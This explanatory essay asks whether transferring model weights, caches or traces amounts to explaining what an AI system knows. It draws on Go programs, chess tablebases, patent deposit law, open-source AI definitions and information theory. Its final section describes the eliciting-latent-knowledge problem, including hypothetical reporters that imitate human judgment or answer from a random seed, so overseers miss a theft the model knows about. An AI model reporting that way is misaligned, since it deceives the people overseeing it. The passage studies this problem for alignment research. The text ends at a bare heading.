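# When does transferring weights or state count as explaining what a system knows?

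## How a system's contents can be handed over without explaining anything

It is hard to explain what a modern AI system has learned and how it arrives at its outputs, because nobody writes down the rules it follows. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic until the outputs are good. Whatever the system knows about its subject ends up in those numbers. Its owner can copy them to somebody else in an afternoon, and the recipient may understand the subject no better than before. A rule that obliges developers to share what their systems know therefore needs a test of whether they have done so, and developers can easily pass the obvious tests without teaching anybody anything.

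A clear example is Daniel Filan's *Challenge* (2021), which dared readers of an AI safety forum to know everything that the best program for the board game Go knows about Go. The best publicly available program at the time was KataGo, a neural network program that plays better than human professionals. Filan meant "everything" literally. The program also had to be the current best or equally strong, so the
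previous year's champion did not count, though Filan offered a "silver medal" for any program that held the top spot at some point after the post. Contestants could build their own, more readable program, as long as it was the best.

Filan also listed things a successful contestant should be able to do. One is to predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an opponent who plays mimic Go, copying its moves, or to other counter-strategies that nobody has tried yet. Another is to write a new program that plays just like the old one "without copying over all the numbers". That condition matters most here because copying the numbers is the normal way to get a program that plays like KataGo, and a person can do it without learning anything about Go.

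KataGo's later history shows why the condition about new strategies matters. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo*, the program's creator explains in a few paragraphs how it works. The network takes a board position and produces a list of plausible moves and an estimate of who will win. A search plays those moves out and applies the network again to the resulting positions. The program then plays against itself, and training pushes the network towards the stronger play that the search found. This explains how the knowledge got into the network, but not what the knowledge is. Researchers later found that KataGo, like nearly every other Go program that people could test, misjudges groups of stones that loop back on themselves. Wu suspects that the network uses a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups but fails on loops, which are rare in the training games. But nobody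 is entirely sure why networks make this mistake, and extra training examples have fixed most of the bad positions but not all. Everybody who had downloaded KataGo already had the weights that produce the error, but having them didn't help anyone predict it.

Filan guessed that success would take ten person-years or more. Later work has addressed much smaller parts of the problem. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), for example, studied how Leela Zero, another open Go network, reads ladders, a single tactic in which one player chases a group of stones across the board.

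### Predicting every move

Many of the replies to Filan complained that nobody had said what "knowing" means for a Go program. One commenter proposed a version that judges could score: a person knows what the program knows if they can predict every move it makes, with a Brier score of zero. (The Brier score averages the squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what then happened, so zero means a perfect record.)

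The same commenter immediately saw how to cheat. The contestant could run a second copy of the program on the same position and report its move. They could work through the source code by hand, or memorise it and work through it in their head. Or they could consult a different program, sticking to positions where every Go program makes the same move.

Banning these methods one at a time leaves others available. If the judges forbid second copies, the contestant can rewrite the code in another programming language or do the sums on paper. The judges could forbid all automation, on the commenter's grounds that any automatic system which predicts the moves accurately is effectively a Go program. But a contestant with a very good memory could still follow memorised steps, which is also running a program, only slowly. The commenter concluded that the judges might have to prohibit Turing machines,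 the standard mathematical model of what a computer can do. That would mean prohibiting algorithms, and the commenter could not say what would be left.

We can treat the program as a function *f* from positions to moves. Anyone who correctly predicts its move in every position is computing *f* somehow. A test based only on positions and moves cannot distinguish between ways of computing *f*, so a copy of the program passes just as a genuine expert does. If the judges rule out every procedure that computes *f*, nobody can pass.

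The commenter's second attempt let contestants study with all the computing help they wanted, then made them predict the program's moves on random positions unaided. This rules out using a second copy of the program, but it also demands more than superhuman skill at Go, since contestants have to match the program's moves exactly, including the bad ones. Filan replied that the aim was closer to propositional knowledge, the kind a person can state, and that contestants could use a computer program if they had written it themselves and it was not just a copy. Filan added that coming up with a satisfactory exact definition was part of the challenge.

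### What there is to hand over

A network small enough to print makes the vocabulary easier. Let it take two numbers and compute

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1).

The numbers 2, −3 and 1 are its **weights**, the learned numbers that, together with the architecture (the layout that fixes which number multiplies what), determine how the network computes. Weights hold everything that training put into the network. An engineer can run them, copy them or train them further, but only with the architecture and enough hardware.

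If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the unit computes 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. This result is an **activation**, a number the network computes internally while processing an input. It is specific to that input and that network. A researcher who has the network can look for patterns in its activations across many inputs, but on their own the activations are just lists of numbers.

The **trace** is the record of every step on that input: 2 × 2 = 4, then −3 × 1 = −3, then 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, then max(0, 2) = 2. Anyone who can do arithmetic can check a trace this short.

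A language model's **KV cache** can also be handed over. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token the cache stores lists of numbers called keys and values. Roughly, when the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find earlier tokens and the values to take something from them. This saves it from reading the earlier text again. The weights stay the same size however much the model reads, but the cache grows with the text. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) describes a memory calculator that therefore estimates the two separately and has a control for context length. A cache is useful to the model that made it, and perhaps to another machine that engineers have fitted to accept it, but a person can't read it.

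Large models have too many weights for a person to read in practice. At one weight per second, without breaks, reading a billion weights would take about 32 years. A billion is small by current standards. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, and reading them would take about 89,000 years. Traces of an ordinary dense network's computation take even longer to read than its weights. The network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so the trace of a single token from a billion-weight model has around two billion steps and would take about 63 years to read.

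Reading the weights faster would not solve the problem. Anyone can read the toy network's three weights at a glance, but they don't show what x₁ and x₂ stand for, or why training produced −3 rather than −5.

### An explanation that always exists

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to understand networks by working out the mechanisms inside them, routinely face this problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that these researchers have unusual access to what they study. They have the weights and the architecture, and they can compute the output for any input, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number at any step. A physicist with the same access could see and move every particle in the universe at will. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that "we understand each individual part; however,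 we do not understand the system."

The same paper formally defines a handover that explains nothing. For a network *f* and an input *x* with *f(x) = y*, the **straightforward explanation** of the output is the trace of *f(x)*. This explanation exists for every network and input, and it is correct in the strongest sense available because the trace is a formal proof that *f(x) = y*. A developer who must explain why a system refused somebody a loan could print the trace and truthfully say that it contains every cause inside the network, without approximation.

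Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not think the trace is usually a good explanation, since it is neither concise nor illuminating. They use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm and the representations it works on, and, at the lowest level, the way the machinery carries it out. The trace belongs to the lowest level, but people generally want to hear about the other two.

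A proof can also convince without explaining when it discloses almost nothing. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that convinces a listener that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as a prediction without an explanation. The trace discloses everything, but it too can convince a listener without helping them understand why the statement is true.

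Chess has had a version of this for decades in the endgame table, a database that lists every legal position with a given set of pieces and the result of each under perfect play. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, recounts how Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built an early one, for king and queen against king and rook, in the early 1980s. The program generated all 1.9 million positions and marked every checkmate with a zero. It then worked backwards, marking a position with a one if a player could mate in one move, and with a two if every legal move led to a position already marked. After half a day of this, more than 1.7 million positions had a number. The largest, 61 half-moves, meant a win in 31 moves.

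The procedure can be described in a paragraph and the answers are perfect, but the table contains no reasons. Strong players told Thompson and Friedel that winning with the queen was easy, then failed against the computer's defence. Walter Browne, three times US champion, could not win in fifty moves from one of the two hardest positions. The table records only results, so Thompson's program would also give up its queen for the rook in a drawn position, because the game was a draw either way.

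The fourteen-year-old Peter Leko, who was staying at Friedel's house, failed too. That night he worked out a winning strategy in his head, and at breakfast he beat the computer with flawless play. The 1.9 million entries don't contain his method, which a person can remember and apply to positions they have never looked at.

Such a method may not always exist. The seven-piece tables described in Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, and one of the wins needs 1,034 half-moves before the decisive capture. Friedel calls play from the larger tables "completely incomprehensible". Even when people do understand an ending, a table may add little beyond a verdict. According to Lichess, analysts needed about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move draws in a 1984 game between Karpov and Kasparov. A newer table confirms that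 it is the only drawing move, but the explanation is still found in the analysts' work.

One of Filan's commenters argued that much of a Go program's knowledge might be something like a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with no reason for the 20,000 coefficients to reduce to anything simpler. If so, a developer who hands over the coefficients has left nothing out. This is a serious objection to asking for full explanations, but a weaker defence of handing over the raw numbers in every case. Leko's night in the dark shows that people sometimes find a method where the table has only entries, and a developer has little reason to look for one if the table alone satisfies the rule.

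The general problem is the **bare transfer**, which means handing over weights, caches, traces or other contents with nothing that makes them understandable. A bare transfer can be complete and accurate, and it passes any test that checks only whether the **recipient**, the person or machine meant to gain the knowledge, now has enough to reproduce the system's outputs. People disagree about what else a test should require so that a bare transfer fails it.

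There are five main views. The first is that anyone who can run a working copy of the system at will has what it knows, and some of Filan's critics thought that only being the program could count as knowing what it knows. The second requires truthful answers on request, so that people can find out any particular thing the system knows even if nobody ever understands all of it. The third requires an explanation to be shorter than the computation it explains, which counts against the trace. The fourth requires that the recipient be able to do something new afterwards, as Leko could at breakfast. The fifth requires that an explanation let the people affected by a system's decisions, or those who oversee the system, contest or correct a decision.

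## The view that a working copy is enough

On the first view, a developer who hands over the weights, the architecture and the code to run them has shared everything the system knows. The recipient can run the system, experiment on it and train it further, just as the developer can. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, thinks weights alone are not enough, but it agrees that people can use them to adapt a model and deploy it in their own projects.

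The best argument for this view is that a copy leaves nothing out, whereas the writer of an explanation chooses what to include and may choose badly or dishonestly. A manual for KataGo written before researchers discovered its trouble with looped groups couldn't have mentioned the problem, but a copy of the weights would have contained it. A copy is also much easier to check than an explanation, because an inspector can run it beside the original on the same inputs.

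### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

There may also be knowledge that nobody can write down in a useful form. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. He rejected the idea that a skilled person first consults a rule and then applies it. Consulting a rule also takes skill, because the person has to pick the right rule for the occasion. If that skill required consulting another rule first, the person would never get started.

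Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the example of riding a bicycle in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Cyclists stay up by steering into the fall, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it doesn't teach anybody to ride.

A commenter on Filan's Go challenge applied the same thought to machines. The commenter doubted that anyone could turn a human athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of statements, and compared what a Go network knows about Go to what a dog knows about running. Filan answered that the statements could be as modest as "it's a good idea to do x in case y". The commenter replied that this would revive the old programme of building AI from hand-written rules, which researchers had largely given up because the rules never covered enough cases.

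If the commenter is right, nobody can comply with a law that requires a written account of everything a system knows, and a copy is the best anyone can provide. But the argument from skill supports less than it seems to. Ryle's and Polanyi's learners acquire the skill themselves, usually after a lot of practice, while a person who downloads KataGo has a program that plays Go well but plays no better than before. They might improve by practising against it for a year, but they would learn from the practice, which the copy only makes possible.

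### Deposits in patent law

Patent offices have dealt with a similar problem for decades. An inventor gets exclusive rights for a limited time in return for disclosing the invention to the public. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the usual test is whether a person skilled in the field could carry out the invention from the application without undue effort (*Further Study on the Sufficiency of Disclosure (Part I)*, 2022). For some living things, a written description can't meet this test. If an inventor isolates a microbe from soil and then mutates it, another laboratory could follow the written steps and end up with a different strain. Inventors can therefore deposit a sample with an approved institution, usually a culture collection, which stores it and supplies it to others.

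The Budapest Treaty of 1977 spares inventors from doing this separately in every country. A member state that allows or requires deposits has to recognise a deposit at any approved institution, and WIPO's *Summary of the Budapest Treaty* lists 53 such institutions as of February 2026. *Need or Opportunity to Make a Deposit*, part of the US patent office's manual for examiners, gives the current American rule. Inventors have to deposit material only if the public needs access to it to make and use the invention. They don't have to deposit material that is already known and readily available, or that others can make without undue experimentation. The institution keeps each sample for at least thirty years, and for at least five years after the latest request for it.

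*Enzo Biochem, Inc. v. Gen-Probe Incorporated* (2002) is the case that comes closest to the first view. It was decided by the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court that hears patent disputes. Enzo had found three stretches of DNA that bind much more to the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea than to a close relative. It put them inside *E. coli*, deposited the bacteria and gave the catalogue numbers in its patent. The patent didn't give the DNA's sequence of chemical letters, which Enzo didn't know when it applied in 1986 because sequencing was very slow at the time.

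American law requires a "written description" of an invention, separately from the requirement that others be able to make it. Earlier in 2002 the same court had ruled that a deposit could not count as a written description, but it reversed itself on rehearing. Even the inventors had not sequenced the DNA, but a skilled person could order the bacteria and cut out the DNA. The court therefore held that referring to a public deposit adequately describes the deposited material when its contents aren't otherwise available in writing.

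But Enzo had also claimed mutated versions of its sequences, and its own expert called their number "astronomical". The deposit didn't settle whether Enzo had described all of these variants, and the court sent the case back for further proceedings. Weights are limited in the same way, because they give a recipient one working example, and the recipient still has to find out which changes would leave it working and why.

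European practice is stricter. Under Rule 31 of the European Patent Convention, an applicant who deposits a sample must also provide any relevant information they have about its characteristics. In case T 418/89, an applicant had deposited a cell line that was supposed to produce certain antibodies. Other people could obtain antibodies from it only after repeated requests to the institution holding it and with much more sophisticated techniques than the institution recommended, and those antibodies differed from the ones claimed. The patent office's appeal board held that the deposit was not enough without a matching written description.

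Computer programs get no such concession. Under the European guidelines, as WIPO summarises them, an applicant can't rely on a program listing as the sole disclosure. The applicant has to describe the invention in ordinary language, so that a reader with general programming skills but no special knowledge of the programming language used can follow it. In 2020 a board applied the general disclosure rules to a neural network that used a blood pressure curve measured at the body's periphery to estimate how much blood the heart pumps. The applicant disclosed little about the training data except that it should cover patients of different ages, sexes, constitutions and states of health. The board found that a skilled person couldn't train the network from this.

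National patent offices disagree about how much of a problem unreadable networks are. In a WIPO survey, Türkiye said that inventions even their designers can't understand would probably fail the disclosure test. Germany said that such networks usually cause no difficulty, provided the applicant says which algorithm to use and how to train it. The German position fits the purpose of the test. If the public only needs to be able to build the invention, instructions are enough, even if nobody understands the result.

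Some lawyers now want to extend deposits to AI. *The AI black box issue and patent disclosure* (Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal, 2025) describes a proposal under which applicants would give the patent office model weights, cleaned training data or a runnable "black box", much as they can already deposit biological material. Examiners and accredited auditors could then reproduce the invention, but only under strict confidentiality. By contrast, the Federal Circuit accepted Enzo's bacteria because the public could get them, and the American rules generally require depositors to lift restrictions on access once the office grants the patent. A confidential deposit might help an examiner decide whether the invention works, but it would not give the public even a working copy.

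### The form that a programmer would prefer

Programmers have argued about working copies for much longer than AI developers have. Most commercial software reaches its users in compiled form, as machine instructions that a person can barely read. Buyers get a working copy, but the open-source movement grew up among people who thought that this wasn't enough.

Clause 2 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* requires developers to provide source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. It rules out deliberately obfuscated code and intermediate forms, such as the output of a translator. A compiled program alone doesn't meet the requirement, even though it contains every instruction.

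It is less clear what this preferred form would be for a neural network. Nobody wrote readable source code for the knowledge in the weights, so the developer has none to withhold. The Open Source Initiative addressed the problem in its Open Source AI Definition, version 1.0 of which came out in October 2024. Besides the weights, it requires the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. It also requires what it calls data information. According to BigDATAwire (2024), this must be detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system", but developers don't have to publish the training data itself. They have to describe all of it, including the parts they can't share, and list where others can get the parts that are public or for sale.

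The decision to leave out the data was controversial, and its defenders relied partly on copyright. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of data information* pointed out that the European Union lets developers copy protected works for data mining, under certain conditions, but doesn't let them republish those works. If open-source developers had to publish their data, only developers of closed models could use this permission. Public-domain data wouldn't solve the problem, because a work can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. The first version of Mickey Mouse, for example, is in the public domain in the United States but still under copyright in Germany because of an 1892 treaty.

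The other defence was that training data isn't really the equivalent of source code. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, data matters for studying a system, but practitioners don't necessarily use it to modify a trained model. A developer from Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, made the same point from experience in the discussion of data information. Retraining even a fairly small model, Mistral 7B, was far beyond the developer's budget, and the weights were "the form I need and want" for using, modifying and sharing a model. The developer cared about the training data for understanding a model, but expected to learn more from a good description of the data than from the raw files.

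The same developer said that in doubtful cases Debian asks whether the original author has some advantage because of what they kept back. If so, the project probably doesn't have all the source. Debian has accepted machine code as the preferred form where the original source was lost, because then nobody had anything better. This is a good test for weights too. A developer who has only the weights, and no idea how they work, isn't hiding an explanation by releasing them alone. But a large AI developer usually also has the data, the training code and its own notes on what the model gets wrong, so a recipient who gets only the weights is worse off than the developer.

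Releasing everything probably wouldn't solve the problem. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that people can't inherently understand a model as they can source code, and that data information is meant to let them understand it. But knowing what was in KataGo's training games helped its creator suggest a reason for its mistakes about loops only after researchers had found those mistakes.

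Another reply to Filan shows how little a reader can learn from a complete recipe. Suppose the best Go program consisted of an instruction to train a network by self-play for a million years and then use it to play. A programmer could understand every line and learn nothing about Go beyond the rules. Running the recipe would produce all of the program's knowledge, but a reader who has only the recipe doesn't have that knowledge yet.

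### Information that a reader can use

The first view assumes that the recipient has received any information contained in what the developer hands over. The standard mathematical theory of information supports this assumption, which is a reason not to use that theory here.

Claude Shannon's theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss *Y* has an uncertainty, or entropy, of *H(Y)* = 1 bit. If we learn something else, *X*, the remaining uncertainty is *H(Y|X)*, and the information that *X* carries about *Y* is the difference:

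I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

This formula describes an ideal reader, who knows exactly how *X* and *Y* relate and can do any amount of computation. Processing *X* never gives this reader more information about *Y* (the data processing inequality), because they could have done the processing themselves.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed what follows for language models. Researchers often test what a model has learned about grammar by training a second, smaller model, called a probe, to read grammatical properties off the first model's activations. Pimentel and colleagues considered BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. They assumed that BERT never produces the same numbers for two different sentences, which is plausible if we ignore rounding.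 In that case an ideal reader could work backwards from the numbers to the sentence. Let *S* be the sentence and *T* a grammatical property of it. Then

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S).

Each step processes the previous step's output, so the amount of information can only stay the same or fall. But the sequence ends where it began, so the amount must be the same at every step. BERT's numbers therefore contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does.

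If having the information were enough, a developer required to share what BERT computes about a Basque sentence could comply by handing over the sentence. A recipient who can't read Basque would then have all the information in Shannon's sense, but that can't be the purpose of a disclosure rule.

Pimentel and colleagues also found that real probes fall short of the theory. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a list of numbers that ignores the rest of the sentence. In theory, BERT's numbers contain at least as much information as fastText's about whether a word is a noun, a verb or something else. Yet in six of eleven languages the probes did no better with BERT, and usually did a little worse. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT's numbers and 0.23 with fastText's. The probes had too few training examples to learn to extract the information that was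 there. The researchers concluded that the field should work out how to define "ease of extraction", but did not attempt it themselves.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered a definition at about the same time. They replace the ideal reader with one who can use only a certain set of prediction rules, which they call *V*. Each rule takes what the reader has seen and gives probabilities for *Y*. We score a rule by its average surprise, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. *H_V(Y|X)* is the lowest average surprise that the rules in *V* can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, when the reader sees *X*. *H_V(Y|∅)* is the same for a reader who sees nothing. The **usable information** is the improvement:

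I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If *V* contains every possible rule, this quantity equals Shannon's information. With a smaller *V*, it can be much less. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. An ideal reader could decrypt them, so in Shannon's theory they contain as much information as the plain text, but a real reader without the key gets almost nothing from them. Decryption creates usable information, although by the data processing inequality no processing can create Shannon's information.

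For example, let *X* be 20 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let *Y* be their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. *Y* is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, so *H(Y)* = 1. *X* determines *Y*, so *H(Y|X)* = 0, and the Shannon information between them is 1 bit.

Now suppose that the reader can use only logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics. It gives each bit a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

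P(Y = 1) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

With *b* and all the weights at zero, the prediction is always one half and the average surprise is 1 bit. Raising *w₁* slightly would help only if strings that start with a 1 had odd parity more than half the time. Exactly half of them do, because the other nineteen bits are equally likely to contain an odd or an even number of ones. The same is true of every other bit, and changing *b* doesn't help either, because the parity is odd half the time overall. The average surprise is therefore flat at this point. It is also a convex function of *b* and the weights, so it is shaped like a bowl and is flat only at the bottom. No choice of weights does better than guessing, so *H_V(Y|X)* = 1 and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

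Now suppose somebody adds the parity to the end of the string as a twenty-first bit. This adds no Shannon information, since the first twenty bits already determined the parity. But the logistic regression can give the new bit a weight of 20, give every other bit a weight of 0, and set *b* to −10. It then assigns a probability of about 0.99995 to the right answer every time. Larger weights bring the surprise as close to zero as we like, so the usable information is now 1 bit.

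A schoolchild who knows what parity is could have counted the ones in the original string, so for that child the usable information was 1 bit from the start. Whether the 20 bits are an adequate disclosure therefore depends on who has to read them. The same problem can occur inside a network. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can hold a lot of total information about it but very little usable information.

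Usable information doesn't fully refute the first view. A recipient with enough hardware can run the copy, and if running it counts among the recipient's methods, the weights are usable for predicting the system's outputs. The same weights may be useless to that recipient for other questions, such as what kinds of position a Go program will misjudge. The measure also needs a particular question, *Y*, and a set of cases with known answers to score the recipient's predictions against. A regulator could use it to test whether a handover helped with questions that somebody had thought to ask, but not whether it conveyed everything the system knows, which seemed to be the main advantage of a complete copy.

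### What cryptographers mean by knowing a secret

Cryptographers wanted a person to be able to prove that they know a password without revealing it, so they needed a definition of knowledge for machines. Roughly, they defined a machine as knowing a secret if an efficient procedure can extract the secret by running the machine, rewinding it and running it again. A **proof of knowledge** is an exchange of messages in which only a machine that knows the secret in this sense can reliably convince the other side.

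In a simplified version of one common kind of proof, the prover has a secret number *w* = 7. It picks a random number *r* = 4 and commits to it in sealed form, so that it can't change it later. The verifier then sends a random challenge *c*, and the prover must answer with *r* + *cw*. For *c* = 3 the answer is 25. In the real version the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that one answer reveals nothing about *w*, and the verifier can check the answer against the sealed numbers. To show that the prover knows *w*, the extraction procedure rewinds it to the moment after it committed to *r* and sends a different challenge, *c* = 5, for which the answer is 39. Subtracting the answers gives 39 − 25 = 14, and dividing by the difference between the challenges gives *w* = 14 / 2 = 7. Any prover that can answer both challenges therefore contains the secret in a form from which it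 can be quickly computed.

One of Filan's commenters similarly proposed that knowing a thing means having a model of the world from which that thing "can be fairly easily extracted". This definition fits the first view because it applies whether the knowledge looks like sentences or like billions of numbers. But it requires only that an extraction procedure exist, and a recipient needs to have that procedure. A developer who hands over weights with a reliable way of getting answers out of them has passed on much more than one who hands over the weights alone.

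Proofs of knowledge also let somebody show that they have a working copy without giving it to anyone. In one proposal that Bonadio and colleagues describe, a patent applicant would publish a kind of digital fingerprint of the model and its training data, along with a cryptographic proof that the model performs as claimed. They suggest that this could satisfy the duty to disclose while keeping the weights secret. It is hard to see how, since the reader would learn that the applicant has a working model but would get neither the model nor an account of it.

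Even a developer who discloses all of a program's code can in principle hide how it works. The open-source rule against deliberate obfuscation is meant to prevent this, but it wouldn't apply to neural networks, because nobody deliberately made them hard to read. An inspector who checks only that the copy runs correctly would pass both an ordinary network and a deliberately disguised program.

### When better tools arrive

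Defenders of the first view can reply that all this depends on the reader's abilities, which improve over time. In 1986, for example, Enzo hadn't read the three pieces of DNA in its deposited bacteria, the longest of which was about 1,300 letters. A laboratory today could routinely sequence the same samples, so people can now get a text out of the unchanged deposit.

The same could happen with weights. Researchers are still improving the tools for reading networks, and each improvement could make models that are already public more informative. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, better tools add rules to *V*, and a reader with more rules to choose from never predicts worse. Someone who received only a written explanation in 2026 can't use the tools of 2036 to find what its author missed. This is a strong reason to require developers to deposit weights even where a rule also requires an explanation.

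The same transfer can fail a test of understanding today and pass it in ten years. A rule has to specify which date counts, or a developer could defend any unreadable handover by promising that somebody will eventually be able to read it. Patent offices use the filing date. WIPO notes that if a skilled person couldn't have carried out the invention from the application on that date, the applicant can't fix the application later by adding what was missing.

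## The view that truthful answers on request are enough

A recipient who can't read a system's weights might still learn what they want to know by asking. In the discussion of Filan's Go challenge, a commenter called Nisan liked the goal of knowing everything the program knows, as long as "know" had a lazy sense. (In programming, a lazy computation produces each value only when it is needed.) Nisan imagined a question-answering system that could correctly explain any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it. Nobody would have to hold all this knowledge at once, which Nisan thought would be too much for one person.

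Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit for AI safety theory, suggested two versions of the lazy goal. One is a question-answerer that can tell people anything the model knows. The other is an object, possibly gigantic, that a person can read any part of. Christiano thought chess endgame tables were a fairly easy case, because a user can look up any position and learn that it is, say, a win for White.

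An endgame table passes this test because anyone can look up everything in it. While choosing a move, a Go network probably represents a good deal about the board that its normal outputs don't reveal. Under the lazy standard, a developer who hands over the network's weights must also supply something that truthfully answers other questions about what the network has worked out. Ensuring that the answers are truthful is very hard.

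### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a vault to explain the difficulty. Eliciting latent knowledge, usually shortened to **ELK**, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers can't check.

In the story, an AI system protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. Its main part is a **predictor**, a model that predicts what the camera will show, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to judge them by the predicted video.

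But some sequences lead to a good video because they interfere with the camera. Suppose one of them would let a thief put a perfect picture of the room in front of the lens and leave with the diamond. To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to represent the picture somehow. In this sense it knows about the theft, while the people watching the video do not.

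The developers therefore add a **reporter**, a second set of outputs that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. They can train it on questions about situations in which people are sure what happened, for example when a weak AI operates the vault. The weak AI may try to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everybody notices. The developers hope that a reporter that learns to answer these easy questions will also answer honestly when nobody can follow what is going on.

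Let *v* be the video so far, *a* the actions, *z* the internal state that the predictor computes from them, and *v′* the video it predicts. Training could produce either of two very different reporters:

- The **direct translator** answers a question *q* according to what *z* represents about it.
- The **human simulator** answers *q* as a person would after seeing *v*, *a* and *v′*.

The direct translator works like a dictionary. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", the translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports which of these places they belong to. The human simulator uses nothing from *z* except what a person could see. The two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" as follows:

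| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind an obvious fake picture | An obvious fake | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The developers can train only on cases like the first three, where people know the answer. Both reporters get all of these right, so they have the same training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), and the data don't favor the translator. If people sometimes mislabel cases, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

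A reporter can therefore have full access to the predictor's state and convey nothing the predictor knows beyond what the video shows. The human simulator receives every number in *z*, but anybody who watched the video could have given its answers. In one way this is worse than only transferring the weights, because the simulator's answers are in plain English and usually right, so people are more likely to mistake them for an explanation than they would a file of weights.

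Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many repairs in their report and find a way for each to fail. For example, a person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. This would penalise a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that imitates the best reasoning people could do from the same evidence. The second reporter would go wrong only when the tampering relied on something no person understands, and people cannot create training examples of such tampering.

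The developers could also penalise complicated reporters. This would favour the translator if looking things up in a dictionary is simpler than modelling how people reason. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty could favour the simulator when the predictor is large enough.

This argument shows that training could produce a simulator, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method with a single plausible failure. They also found it plausible that ordinary training would work, because the predictor must already understand the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem can be solved at perhaps 50%.

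### A reporter that uses the state as a random seed

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea started from pairs of situations with the same video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must answer the same way in both, because it uses only what people can see, but the translator's answers differ. The developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

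The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a **random seed**, a number from which a program makes arbitrary choices. The reporter works out which situations people would consider possible after seeing the video, and how likely they would think each one. It then uses the state to pick one and answers as if that situation were real.

Suppose that after a certain kind of video and some complicated actions, people think there is a 90% chance that the diamond is still there. The reporter could answer "no" if the last digit of an activation unrelated to the diamond is 0, and "yes" otherwise. When people are sure of the answer, as they are in all the training cases, this reporter gives their answer, so it does as well in training as the other two.

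If people are right about the odds, the diamond is missing in 10 out of 100 such cases. The reporter will also answer "no" about 10 times, but on average only one of these will be a real theft. The state completely determines the answer, so in Shannon's terms the answer carries

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of information about the state. Beyond what people can already see, it carries 0 bits about the diamond. An inspector who checked only that a reporter's answers depend on what happens inside the system would approve this one.

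Other entrants suggested rewarding useful answers. If the answers have to be useful to another AI, the reporter can communicate in code, for instance by choosing between two phrasings that mean the same thing to a person. If they have to help a person predict the rest of the video, the Center argues that the human simulator may do better than the translator. The simulator describes a world that works as people expect, and it has already taken the predicted video into account, so a person who reasons from its answers will predict that video well. Judging an explanation by what its recipient can do afterwards has the same problem, because a recipient can get better at predicting what a camera will show while being wrong about what is in the room.

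### What it would mean to know as much as the system

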